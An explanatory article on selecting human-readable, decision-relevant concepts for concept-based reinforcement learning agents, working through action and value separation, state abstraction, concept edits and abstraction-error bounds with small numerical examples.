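# Decision-relevant concepts: choosing human-readable concepts that separate situations requiring different actions

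## How an agent decides through concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent is usually a neural network that turns raw input, such as the pixels of a screen, directly into an action, and a person who inspects the network sees only numbers. Concept-based agents first describe the situation as a list of readable yes-or-no properties, called concepts, such as "the door is open", and then choose an action using only that list. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) proposes choosing which concepts to list by whether they are decision-relevant, meaning that removing one would make the agent confuse states that require different actions.

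### States, actions and action values

A commuter has an electric bicycle that charges only on days when she leaves it at home. Each morning she either rides or takes the bus. A ride on a full battery is worth 10 points to her and leaves the battery low the next morning. A ride on a low battery is worth 5 points because it is slow and sweaty, and the battery stays low. Taking the bus is worth 4 points, and the battery is full the next morning.

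The condition of the battery is the state, riding and taking the bus are the actions, and the points are the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much she values future points. A point tomorrow is worth γ points today, and a point the day after is worth γ². Here γ is 0.5, which makes her very impatient but keeps the arithmetic short.

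The quantity that matters most for everything later is the action value, Q(s,a): the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Written out,

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a,

where R is the reward, E is the average over whatever chance is involved, and the policy picks every action after a₀. For the policy "ride when full, take the bus when low", the values come out like this:

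| Battery | Action | Points today | Battery tomorrow | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | ride | 10 | low | 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 16 |
| full | bus | 4 | full | 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 |
| low | ride | 5 | low | 5 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 |
| low | bus | 4 | full | 4 + 0.5 × 16 = 12 |

In the sums, 16 and 12 are the values of waking up with a full or a low battery, respectively, and then following the policy. On a low battery, the ride earns more today than the bus, 5 points against 4, but the bus has the higher action value because it leaves the battery full for tomorrow. No action has a higher value than the policy's choice in either state, so this policy is optimal.

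"The battery is full" is the only description she needs to choose an action. "It is Tuesday" is just as easy to read but doesn't help her choose.

The formal name for such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

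### From picture to concepts to action

A concept policy in the wide sense has two parts. The concept detector, g, takes the raw state s and returns a vector of yes-or-no values, one for each concept in the set. The concept policy proper, π, takes that vector and returns an action:

action = π(g(s)).

The raw state affects the action only through the concept vector. If two states have the same vector, the agent has to treat them alike, however different they look on the screen.

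One example comes from MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds that researchers use as test problems. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes a version in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object or toggle one (two other actions, drop and done, have no use here). Success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so faster success earns more, and failure earns 0.

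In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) trained concept policies on pictures of this game. They describe each picture by twelve properties: the agent's column, row and direction, the key's column and row, the door's column and row, whether the door is open, and, for each of the four directions, whether the agent could move one cell that way. Seven of the twelve take more than two values. Splitting those seven into yes-or-no concepts, such as "the agent is in column 1" and "the agent is in column 2", gives 46 concepts in total. Raman and colleagues' concept bank for the same game has 44 because they allow five values for each of the key's coordinates instead of six.

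Suppose the agent stands in column 2, row 3, facing right. It has already picked up the key, and the closed door is in the cell in front of it. The detector receives the picture and returns yes for "the agent is in column 2", "the agent is in row 3", "the agent faces right" and "the door is in column 3". It returns no for "the door is open" and "the cell to the right is free". The key is no longer on the grid, and the labelling instructions of Ye and colleagues give a missing key the position (0, 0), so the description indirectly shows that the agent is carrying it. Given this vector, a good concept policy picks "toggle".

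The door opens and the game produces a new picture. The new vector differs from the old one only in that "the door is open" and "the cell to the right is free" are now both yes. The same policy picks "forward" when given the new vector.

In practice, a detector network produces a score for each concept, and the designer has to decide whether to round that score. Ye and colleagues take the most probable value of each property. Raman and colleagues pass the unrounded scores, called logits, to the policy to preserve information, even though their theory treats concepts as strictly yes or no.

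### Where the design comes from and how people train it

The approach comes from image classification. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that graded knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and identified bird species through 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. They credit the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals, which were later replaced by networks that predicted labels directly from pixels. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) applied the design to sequential decisions, with teams of robots playing tag. Their concepts included whether an opponent was within tagging range and which strategy the other team was following.

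For classification, Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the two parts. In independent training the detector learns to predict the concepts from the input, while the second part learns to predict the label from the true concept values, which it will not have once the model is in use. Sequential training begins with the detector and then trains the second part on the detector's actual output, mistakes included, so the second part can adapt to them. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise a weighted sum,

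total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss,

where a loss is a measure of error and λ sets how much weight the concepts get. With λ near zero the model is an ordinary network under no pressure to make its concepts mean anything. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential kind. In between, the model can bend its version of a concept a little if that improves the final answer, which helps accuracy and makes the label on the concept slightly less trustworthy.

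In reinforcement learning, the agent has no labels giving the right action for each state, so a reward-based loss replaces the task loss. Zabounidis and colleagues train this way, and *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes a general version of the method that can be added to any standard learning algorithm.

Joint training needs many concept labels. It requires the true concept values for every state the agent reaches, and the agent keeps reaching new ones, whereas a classifier needs labels only for a fixed set of images. When Ye and colleagues ran the joint method of Zabounidis and colleagues on the key-and-door game, it used 4 million concept labels. Labelling a small batch of states at the start does not solve this, because an untrained agent stays near its starting point, and a detector trained only on those states may have almost no examples of an open door.

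Their own method therefore alternates between training the concept detector and training the policy. The current agent plays and collects pictures, an annotator labels a selection of them, and the detector trains on the labels. The detector then stays frozen while the policy learns from reward, and the improved agent collects the next batch. In the key-and-door game, two rounds and 300 labels were enough for the agent to get 99% of the reward of an agent that learns from the true concept values. The latter's reward is 0.97, which is close to perfect and corresponds to reaching the goal in about a thirtieth of the allowed steps. The game's source code supplied the labels, so they had no errors, and a human labeller would presumably do somewhat worse.

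Raman and colleagues use the plain sequential order. They train the detectors on 50,000 steps of play and the policy afterwards.

### What a concept edit does

A concept edit, called an intervention in the literature, is a person's change to a concept value while the agent runs. The person overwrites one or more entries of the concept vector, and the rest keep the detector's values. The policy then recomputes its action from the mixed vector, with the network's weights unchanged. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) writes this computation as f(c̃), where c̃ has the true values for the chosen concepts and the predicted values for all others.

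In the closed-door example, if the detector wrongly returns yes for "the door is open", the policy picks "forward" and the agent walks into the door. If a person spots the error and changes the value to no, the policy picks "toggle" instead. Ye and colleagues show two cases from this game in which correcting that concept alone was enough to correct the action.

The edit changes only a value inside the model, as Koh and colleagues emphasize, so the door stays shut until the agent toggles it. Because the detector processes each new picture separately, it can make the same mistake at the next step, and then the person has to repeat the edit.

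If the policy runs on unrounded scores, a person correcting a concept must choose a number to stand for "yes" or "no". For their bird classifier, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for yes and the 5th for no, a choice they describe as ad hoc. Some concepts also have to be edited together. To change the agent's described position from column 2 to column 3, a person has to switch one concept off and another on. Koh and colleagues likewise edit all of a bird's wing-colour concepts at once.

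People usually edit concepts to correct mistakes, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an edit can also give the model a hint. For example, a radiologist might enter "bone spurs" before the model has processed the x-ray. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses "intervention" more broadly, to include changing the raw input until a concept appears or disappears. Here, a concept edit changes only the concept values.

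Most of the experiments don't involve a person. Koh and colleagues have a program look up the true values, and Raman and colleagues assume that an edited concept becomes 100% accurate. This is optimistic, because a tired human supervisor can make mistakes.

### Choosing the list by hand

An edit can only overwrite an existing entry, and the entries are fixed before training starts. According to Raman and colleagues, practitioners usually start with a well-performing but uninterpretable agent and choose a first set of concepts that seem sensible for the task. They train a concept policy on that set, measure its reward, add or remove some concepts, and train again. Each round requires domain knowledge and a full training run, which can take hours, and the process doesn't guarantee that the final set is the best available.

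Raman and colleagues typically let the agent keep a quarter of the concept bank. For MiniGrid, that means 11 of 44 concepts. There are about 7.7 billion such sets, too many to try them all.

The main reason not to keep all 44 concepts is that a person can check a handful at a glance but will struggle with a few hundred (the bank for the video game Pong has 228). But each omission removes information that the policy cannot recover. Zabounidis and colleagues call it a strict assumption in practice that the concepts alone suffice to infer the right action. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further and calls incomplete concept sets the typical case in real data, since labels are expensive and it is hard to foresee which concepts a task will need.

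That foresight is harder in sequential tasks than it is for birds or x-rays, because a concept can become useful many steps after the agent reads it. Raman and colleagues note that knowing where the door is helps only an agent that can first get the key. One concept can also substitute for another. In the example above, "the door is open" and "the cell to the right is free" changed together when the agent toggled the door. Either concept is enough to separate the two situations, but if both are removed, the situations have identical vectors, and an agent with one fixed action per vector will either push against the closed door forever or keep opening and shutting it. A designer who tests concepts by removing them one at a time could find each dispensable and cut both.

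## Which states a concept set must keep apart

Raman and colleagues base their definition of decision-relevance on failures like the one caused by the missing door concepts, and express it as two conditions on pairs of states.

Action separation is the condition that states with different optimal actions get different concept descriptions. If π* is an optimal policy and g(s) is the concept vector for state s, then for every pair of states s and s′,

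if π*(s) ≠ π*(s′), then g(s) ≠ g(s′).

Value separation is stronger. It is the condition that states with different optimal action values get different descriptions. Write Q*(s,·) for the whole list of action values in s, one per action, when the agent follows the optimal policy afterwards. Then

if Q*(s,·) ≠ Q*(s′,·), then g(s) ≠ g(s′).

In Raman and colleagues' example, four states numbered 1 to 4 form a ring, and at each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 point for each step it begins in an odd state and nothing for a step it begins in an even one. With a discount factor of 0.9, which reproduces the results they report, the optimal action values are:

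| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 3 | 9.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 or 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 |

The agent should stay in odd states and leave even ones. The concept "the number is even" satisfies both conditions, and a policy that uses it earns 9.5 on average over the four starting states. The concept "the number is divisible by 3" is true only in state 3, so states 1, 2 and 4 share a description. The best single action for those three is to move, but moving is a mistake in state 1, so the average drops to 9.1.

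### Ties between optimal actions

Value separation normally implies action separation. If two states have the same value for every action, the same action is optimal in both. States with different optimal actions must therefore differ in at least one action value, so value separation gives them different descriptions.

Two states with different best actions also have different action values, unless actions tie. In states 2 and 4 of the ring, left and right are both worth 9, so a policy that goes left from 2 and right from 4 is optimal. Under that policy, action separation read literally requires a concept that distinguishes 2 from 4, even though their action values are identical. *Decision-Centered Abstractions via Orthogonal Estimation of Difference-of-Q Functions* (Cao and Zhou, 2024) avoids this problem by fixing a rule for breaking ties. If the agent always takes the leftmost of the best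 actions, for example, the implication holds without exception. The reverse implication still fails, since two states with action values (0, 2) and (0, 5) have the same best action but different values.

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, handle ties differently. They let the agent ignore a variable if at least one action is optimal in all the states that then look alike. Suppose ignoring a variable makes three states look alike, and left and right tie for best in the first, right and forward in the second, and forward and left in the third. Any two of these states share an optimal action, but no action is optimal in all three, so the agent can't ignore the variable. Because Finton (2004), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, compares states two at a time, he requires their sets of preferred actions to be equal, not merely to overlap.

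### An optimal policy that the agent fails to learn

Action separation guarantees that a good concept policy exists, but the agent may not find it. Jong and Stone show this with a game that has four states, described by two binary variables, X and Y. The agent has two actions, drawn as a solid and a dashed arrow.

When X = 0, the solid action earns nothing and leads to a rich state, while the dashed action earns 1 point and leads to a poor state. Both of these states have X = 1 and differ only in Y. In the rich state, either action earns 3 points and ends the game. In the poor state, either action also ends the game, but solid earns nothing and dashed earns 1 point. Without discounting, the action values are:

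| State | Solid | Dashed | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | solid |
| X = 1, rich | 3 | 3 | either |
| X = 1, poor | 0 | 1 | dashed |

The policy "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1" is optimal and doesn't use Y. Jong and Stone therefore call Y policy irrelevant. A concept set containing only the concept "X is 1" has action separation, as long as we break the tie in the rich state by choosing dashed.

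An agent that has only that concept and learns action values from experience cannot distinguish the rich state from the poor one, so it learns a single value, v, for reaching X = 1. From X = 0, the solid action appears to be worth 0 + v and the dashed action 1 + v. The dashed action looks better by 1 point whatever v is, so more experience doesn't help. The agent takes the dashed action twice and collects 2 points instead of 3.

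The distinctions an agent needs to represent the optimal policy may not be enough for it to learn that policy. Jong and Stone credit this point to McCallum, whose *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State* (1995) uses a maze to show it.

Applying value separation would have shown the need for Y. The rich state has action values (3, 3) and the poor state (0, 1), so they differ by 3 for the solid action and by 2 for the dashed one. Raman and colleagues call the larger difference, 3, the Q-distance between the two states. Since it isn't zero, the concept set needs Y or another concept that separates the same states.

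According to Finton, an agent that merges states needing different actions acts wrongly in at least one of them. If it merges states with very different values, it may act correctly in all of them but still choose the wrong action one step earlier, because it cannot recognise that one of them is an opportunity or a pitfall.

How much this matters depends on how the agent learns. An agent that compared the total rewards of whole policies would find that solid followed by dashed earns 3 and dashed followed by dashed earns 2. Walsh, Li and Littman note in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (2006) that methods that search over policies may still work when the merged states share only their optimal action. Raman and colleagues train their concept policies with proximal policy optimization. This method adjusts the policy directly, but it also uses learned state values to judge actions,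 so it may not avoid the problem entirely.

Jong and Stone address this problem by letting the agent ignore Y only inside temporary routines, called options. The agent learns when to start an option just as it learns when to take any other action, and it learns to avoid options that reduce its reward.

They also found that ties between actions make irrelevance hard to detect. In one training run, the two actions in the rich state, both truly worth 3, were estimated at 3.00 and 2.60, so Y appeared to matter. They then trained 25 times and tested statistically whether a single action was at least as good as the other for both values of Y. The test did not reject ignoring Y (p-values of 0.37 and 0.73) but strongly rejected ignoring X (p-values of 0.001 or less).

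### How fine the grouping has to be

Raman and colleagues treat concepts as a special case of state abstraction, which is any rule for grouping states so that the agent treats each group as a single state. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the existing rules into five types by what the merged states must have in common. David Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), restates the definitions, and Walsh and colleagues summarise which types are safe to use. The table lists the types from the finest grouping to the coarsest. Planning here means solving the merged problem by calculation, and Q-learning is a standard method for learning action values from experience.

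| Merged states must share | Planning gives an optimal policy | Q-learning gives an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| the reward for each action and the chance of moving to each merged group | yes | yes |
| all action values under every policy | yes | yes |
| all optimal action values | yes | yes |
| the optimal action and its value | yes | yes, though the learned values may never settle |
| the optimal action | not always | not always |

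A grouping that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in all the rows below it. Value separation is the condition in the "all optimal action values" row, because if states with different values always get different vectors, then states with the same vector have the same values. Action separation is the condition in the bottom row.

Grouping by rewards and transitions is known as bisimulation, and *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) counts it among the strictest forms of abstraction. It can keep apart states that value separation allows the agent to merge. With a discount factor of 0.5, a state that gives 10 points now and a state that gives 20 points one step later have the same value but different dynamics. An agent can merge these two states and still choose well, but it then can't predict when the points will arrive.

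The table also shows that value separation is stricter than necessary. Planning works if merged states share the optimal action and its value, and Q-learning mostly does too, so the agent doesn't need the exact values of actions it should never take. In a grid world from Walsh and colleagues, for example, each state consists of a position (X and Y), a colour number and a counter. One pointless action changes the colour, with a penalty that increases with the current colour number, and another changes the counter for a fixed penalty.

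The agent has to keep X, Y and the colour to preserve all optimal action values, because the colour determines how bad a mistake is. It needs only X and Y to preserve the optimal action and its value. X alone preserves the optimal action, but planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy.

A designer who requires value separation may therefore use a place in a small concept set for something like the colour, which never changes what the agent should do. Raman and colleagues accept this because the performance guarantee they rely on requires merged states to have similar values for every action, including bad ones.

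If a concept set preserves only the differences between action values, and drops whatever raises or lowers them all together, the agent can choose the wrong action at an earlier state. Cao and Zhou give an example in which two later states have action values (100, 101) and (0, 1), so the second action is better by 1 point in both. At an earlier state, one action gives no immediate reward and leads to the state worth 101, and another gives a reward of 50 and leads to the state worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, these actions are worth 0 + 0.9 × 101 = 90.9 and 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 50.9. If the agent merges the two later states, both actions appear to have the same future, so it chooses the worse action for its immediate reward of 50.

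Cao and Zhou still use groupings of this kind because they estimate action values from the full state and need the smaller description only for the final choice. Raman and colleagues also estimate action values from full states when they select concepts, but their concept policy then has to learn from the concepts alone.

### Why relevance belongs to the set

Whether a concept is decision-relevant depends on which other concepts the agent has. Jong and Stone point out that if an agent can ignore a group of variables, it can ignore any part of that group, but if it can ignore each variable separately, it can't always ignore them all together. Their example is a variable that always matters and an exact copy of it. The agent can ignore either one but not both, as with "the door is open" and "the cell to the right is free".

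Concept banks contain many such overlaps. Raman and colleagues' bank for the key-and-door game has two concepts for the state of the door, presumably "open" and "closed", and the value of either one determines the other. It also has four concepts for the agent's direction, exactly one of which is true at any time, so any three determine the fourth. Removing just one of these six concepts from the full bank therefore merges no states, so none of them would count as decision-relevant. But an agent lacking all six would not know which way it faces and could not tell directly whether the door is open.

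Testing concepts one at a time is safe if every combination of concept values can occur. Cao and Zhou prove this for differences between action values, and the same reasoning works for the action values themselves. If two states differ in three concepts, and changing any one of these concepts alone never changes an action value, we can change the three in turn until the first state's description matches the second's. Each step leads to a state that can occur and leaves the action values unchanged, so the two states have the same values and the agent can merge them. If one concept duplicates another, the argument fails at the first step, because no state has the original true and the copy false.

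Conversely, two concepts can be useless alone but essential together. Suppose a stairwell light has one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and is on when exactly one of them is up. An agent should flip a switch when the light is off and do nothing when it is on. Its two candidate concepts are "the upstairs switch is up" and "the downstairs switch is up", and all four combinations are equally common. If the agent has only one of these concepts, the light is equally likely to be on or off whatever the concept's value, so the agent can only guess. With both concepts, it always chooses correctly.

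Methods that score concepts individually can miss such a pair. Raman and colleagues compare their approach with a greedy baseline that splits the states by each concept and measures how much the action values still vary within each group. In the stairwell, neither switch alone reduces that variation, so the baseline would score each no higher than an irrelevant concept.

A designer has to check that at least one concept in the set differs between the two states in each pair that needs separating. In the stairwell there are four such pairs, each with one state where the light is on and one where it is off. Two of the pairs differ only in the upstairs switch and the other two only in the downstairs switch, so both concepts have to stay. If one concept duplicates another, both separate the same pairs, so one of them can be removed.

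Adding a concept never merges states that were already separated, so the full bank of concepts separates at least as many pairs of states as any selection from it. Choosing concepts only becomes difficult when the designer limits their number.

### Concepts that vary, predict or reconstruct

Simpler ways of ranking concepts can favour ones that don't help the agent choose. One is to prefer concepts with high variance. A concept that is true in a fraction p of situations has a variance of p(1 − p), which is highest when the concept is true half the time. Suppose the commuter with the electric bicycle finds her cycle path under water one morning in a hundred, and riding through would ruin the battery. "The path is under water" has a variance of 0.0099, while "the date is an even number" has a variance of almost 0.25, so ranking by variance puts the date first.

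Raman and colleagues observed a similar failure in the key-and-door game. Neither a variance ranking nor their greedy baseline selected the direction concepts, although an agent must know which way it is facing to decide whether to go forward or turn. Their method, which selects for decision-relevance, picked three of the four direction concepts on average, which is enough to infer the fourth.

Predictive accuracy is a better guide, but its usefulness depends on what the concept predicts. "It is Tuesday" predicts tomorrow's weekday perfectly but is no use to the commuter. A concept that predicts reward can be just as useless. If she gets a bonus of 100 points on payday however she travels, "today is payday" predicts her points far better than the state of the battery does, but it never changes whether she should ride.

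Value separation doesn't rule out the payday concept either, because the bonus raises the value of both actions by 100. Action separation does rule it out, and leaving it out is safe here because nothing she does affects when payday comes. In Cao and Zhou's counterexample, by contrast, the agent's choice determined which of the two states it reached.

The same distinction matters in discharge planning. Cao and Zhou cite research in which a patient's priority depends on how much an extra day in hospital changes their risk of readmission. A moderate-risk patient who would benefit from another day has a stronger claim to the bed than a high-risk patient who would not. The concept "the patient is at high risk" could therefore predict readmission very well and still be a poor basis for deciding whom to discharge.

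A third option is to keep the concepts that best reconstruct the input. For example, the commuter's bicycle might take a 100-pixel picture each morning, with one pixel showing the battery light and the other 99 showing a wall in sun or shade. If there is room for only one concept, this criterion favors "the wall is in the sun", which recovers 99 pixels, over "the battery is full", which recovers one, regardless of what the commuter has to decide. Finton likewise objects that methods that cluster inputs by similarity ignore what the task requires.

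These rankings sometimes agree with decision-relevance. When Raman and colleagues applied their method to a standard collection of bird photographs, it selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had chosen by hand, and so did the variance ranking. There, the concepts that best predicted the species also varied most. The bird results are therefore no evidence that selecting for decision-relevance is better than ranking by variance, and such evidence has to come from tasks like the key-and-door game.

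## What a missed distinction costs

A designer who can keep only a few concepts usually has to leave some states merged. Some mergers cost almost nothing and others ruin the policy, so Raman and colleagues measure how far apart the merged states are by their Q-distance, the largest difference between their action values:

D(s,s′) = maxₐ |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)|.

The abstraction error of a concept set is the largest Q-distance between any two states that share a concept description:

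ε(g) = max D(s,s′) over all pairs with g(s) = g(s′).

The action values here are those of the optimal policy. A concept set with value separation has an abstraction error of zero, because it merges only states whose action values are identical. An error of 2 means that two merged states differ by 2 points in the value of some action, possibly one the agent should never take.

### The ring in full

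In the ring of four states, the agent earns points only in odd states. Staying in an odd state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An even state is one step away from an odd one, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The concept "the number is even" has ε = 0, and its policy gets the optimal average of 9.5.

The concept "the number is divisible by 3" merges states 1, 2 and 4. Their action values differ most for staying, which is worth 10 in state 1 and 8.1 in the other two, so ε = 1.9.

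The agent now needs one action for all three merged states. If it stays, it earns nothing from states 2 and 4, and the average over the four starting states is 5. Moving left is much better (moving right is equally good, by symmetry):

| Start | Path | Value | Optimal value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 3, 3, … | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3, … | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 | 9 | 0.81 |
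| 3 | 3, 3, 3, … | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3, … | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 0 |

The average is 9.07. The agent's only mistake is leaving state 1, and correcting the concept "divisible by 3" can't prevent it, because the concept already has its true value there.

### Where the bound comes from

Raman and colleagues take their performance guarantee from Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. If merged states have action values within ε of each other, then in every state s

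V*(s) − V_g(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²,

where V* is the value under the optimal policy and V_g is the value under the policy that solves the merged problem. The merged problem treats each group as one state, whose rewards and transition probabilities are a weighted average of its members'. The proof works for any weights. It has three steps, and the ring with equal weights shows what happens in each.

The proof first bounds the error in the merged problem's action values. Averaging the true action values within a group gives a number within ε of each member's. But a group's value in the merged problem also depends on the values of the groups that come next, which have errors too. If e is the largest error, then e is at most ε from the averaging plus γe from the next step. Solving e ≤ ε + γe gives e ≤ ε/(1 − γ), which explains one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

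In the ring, the agent earns an average of a third of a point per step in the merged group, and moving left takes it out of the group to state 3 a third of the time. The group's value is 8.33, lower than the true value of any of its members. Staying for one step then appears to be worth 0.33 + 0.9 × 8.33 = 7.83, but in state 1 it is worth 10. The error of 2.17 is larger than ε, so some of it must be inherited.

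The best action may look worse than it is by up to e, and another may look better than it is by up to e. An agent that picks the action with the highest apparent value can therefore lose up to 2e, or 2ε/(1 − γ), in a single choice.

Finally, the agent may make such a mistake at every step, so the other factor is the discounted sum 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (Singh and Yee, 1994) addressed this part of the problem much earlier. It slightly tightened a 1987 result showing that small errors in the values can't make an agent's performance arbitrarily bad.

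For "divisible by 3", the three steps give 19, 38 and 380.

The guarantee applies to an exact solution of the merged problem. The concept policy with the best average reward does at least as well as that solution on average, but a network that stops learning before it finds a good policy can do worse than the bound.

### How loose the bound is

The bound allows a loss of 380 points in the ring, where the worst actual loss is 0.9 and no policy can earn more than 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most any policy can earn is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound says something only if

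2ε/(1 − γ)² < 1/(1 − γ), that is, ε < (1 − γ)/2.

For the ring, ε would have to be below 0.05. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it would have to be below 0.005, even though action values can then be as high as 100. In *RAAM*, Petrik and Subramanian criticize a closely related bound for the same reason, because the loss it permits grows faster than the total reward any policy can earn as γ approaches 1.

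To test how much reward agents actually lose, Abel and colleagues solved several small problems, merged states whose values for every action were within ε of each other, and measured the reward of the resulting policy. Their discount factor was 0.95, so the bound is informative only for ε below 0.025.

One of the problems was Taxi, in which the agent drives a passenger to a destination. States began to merge when ε reached about 0.02. The policy kept its full value until about 0.025, and then the value dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that an agent earns nothing once it lacks information it needs to reach the goal. The drop comes where the bound stops guaranteeing anything, but this is probably a coincidence, since that limit depends only on γ and not on the task.

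In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, the value fell smoothly instead, because many policies were nearly optimal and some remained possible after each merger. The key-and-door game has a goal like Taxi's, so removing its concepts one by one might cause no loss at first and then a sudden, large one.

### What the bound can and cannot tell a designer

When ε is zero, the bound still guarantees that the agent loses nothing, whatever the discount factor. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with Upworld, a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns where the agent can move left, right or up and earns reward at the top. All the states in a row have the same action values, so merging each row reduces 40 states to 10 without losing any reward. Even a grid a thousand columns wide would reduce to 10 states. The bound also guarantees that in any given task the loss shrinks to zero as ε does, so a designer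 can safely merge states with almost identical action values.

But a concept set with a large ε isn't necessarily bad. Moving up is always optimal in Upworld, so an agent with no concepts can act perfectly. Yet if the reward is 1 point, merging the whole grid gives an abstraction error of about 7, and the bound allows a loss of more than 5,000 points.

The bound also can't rank two imperfect concept sets. Suppose the only concept in the ring is "the number is below 5", which is true in all four states. The abstraction error is 1.9 and the bound is 380, the same as for "divisible by 3". But the agent has to take the same action in every state, and its average value is 5 instead of 9.07. The abstraction error depends only on the worst merged pair, so it doesn't reflect how many other pairs the concept separates.

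A set with a smaller error can even be the worse choice. Suppose a trader decides each morning whether to sell umbrellas or ice cream. Her takings depend on the weather and on whether it is market day, and her choice has no effect on later days:

| Day | Umbrellas | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| rainy market day | 10 | 9 |
| dry market day | 9 | 10 |
| rainy ordinary day | 4 | 3 |
| dry ordinary day | 3 | 4 |

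The concept "it is raining" merges market days with ordinary days. Its abstraction error is 6, but she always sells the right thing when she uses it. The concept "it is market day" merges rainy days with dry ones and has an error of only 1. With that concept alone, she can't respond to the weather, and she loses a point whenever she guesses wrong. If she chose the concept with the smaller error, she would pick "it is market day".

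To show how concept edits affect reward, Raman and colleagues assume that, when all concept values are correct, a set of concepts with a smaller abstraction error never gives a lower average reward. They don't prove this, and both the ring and the trader are counterexamples. Their selection algorithm handles such cases better than the assumption suggests, because it also requires the chosen concepts to separate most pairs of states with different optimal actions. This requirement rules out "it is market day" for the trader.

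In *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026) split the error from merging states into two parts, which are also separate in the trader's example. The first, d, is the largest difference between the optimal values of merged states. The second, δ, is what the agent loses in one step because merged states must share an action. Guan et al. prove that the values in the merged problem are wrong by at most (d + δ)/(1 − γ).

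For "divisible by 3", d is 1 and δ is 0.15 if the merged states have equal weights. The limit is then 11.5. The first step of Abel and colleagues' proof gives a limit of 19, and the actual error is 1.67.

A rainy market day and a dry one are each worth 10 points to the trader if she sells the right thing. Merging them therefore gives a d of zero, and all of the loss comes from δ. Guan and colleagues point out that this loss can't be detected from state values alone, so their algorithm compares action values to decide which groups to split, much as Raman and colleagues use Q-distance.

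A designer with enough data can also compare candidate groupings directly. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) gives a statistical test for doing this. A coarse grouping is less accurate but needs less data to learn from, and the method accounts for this smaller data requirement, which is not part of the abstraction error.

### Rare states and common ones

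Because the abstraction error is a maximum, a merger that matters one morning in a hundred counts as much as one that matters every day. The commuter whose cycle path occasionally floods would get the same ε if the path flooded every other morning. A maximum makes sense for a guarantee that has to hold in every state. But Raman and colleagues' goal for concept selection is the average reward over starting states, which depends on how often each state occurs.

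Averaging the errors instead, with each state weighted by its frequency, can hide a very large error in one state. *Performance Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration* notes that converting an average error into a worst-case one can mean multiplying by the number of states. With a million equally weighted states, the average error can be 0.001 even if one state has an error of 1,000. The paper avoids this by limiting how far the agent's future visits can concentrate on a few states.

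*Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* (Van Roy, 2006) gives an example in which the outcome depends on the weights. In a simplified version, the agent incurs costs instead of earning rewards, and the designer merges all odd-numbered states into one group and all even-numbered states into another. The agent can stay in state 1 at no cost. In state 2, it can either move to state 1 at no cost or stay at a cost of 17 points. Each remaining odd state costs the agent 1 point once and leads to state 1, while each remaining even state gives the agent 1 point once and leads to state 2.

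The agent should move from state 2 to state 1. But suppose there are very many states and the merged problem weights them equally. In the average odd state, the agent loses 1 point and moves to another odd state, so being in the odd group appears to mean losing 1 point per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, that loss totals 10 points. Being in the even group appears to mean gaining 10 points. The apparent difference is 20 points, or 18 after one step of discounting, which is more than the 17-point penalty for staying in state 2. The agent therefore stays there and loses 17 points at every step, a discounted total of 170, although the optimal values of merged states never differ by more than 1 point.

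Each factor of 1/(1 − γ) equals 10 in this example. The first arises because the merged problem turns a one-off penalty into a permanent one, and the second because the agent then permanently incurs a real penalty to avoid it. Van Roy proves that with equal weights a loss of this size is possible for any discount factor, so no proof could remove the squared term from his bound. However, he measures the error by state values. Using Q-distance would have revealed the problem with this merger, because staying in state 2 is far worse than any action in the other even states.

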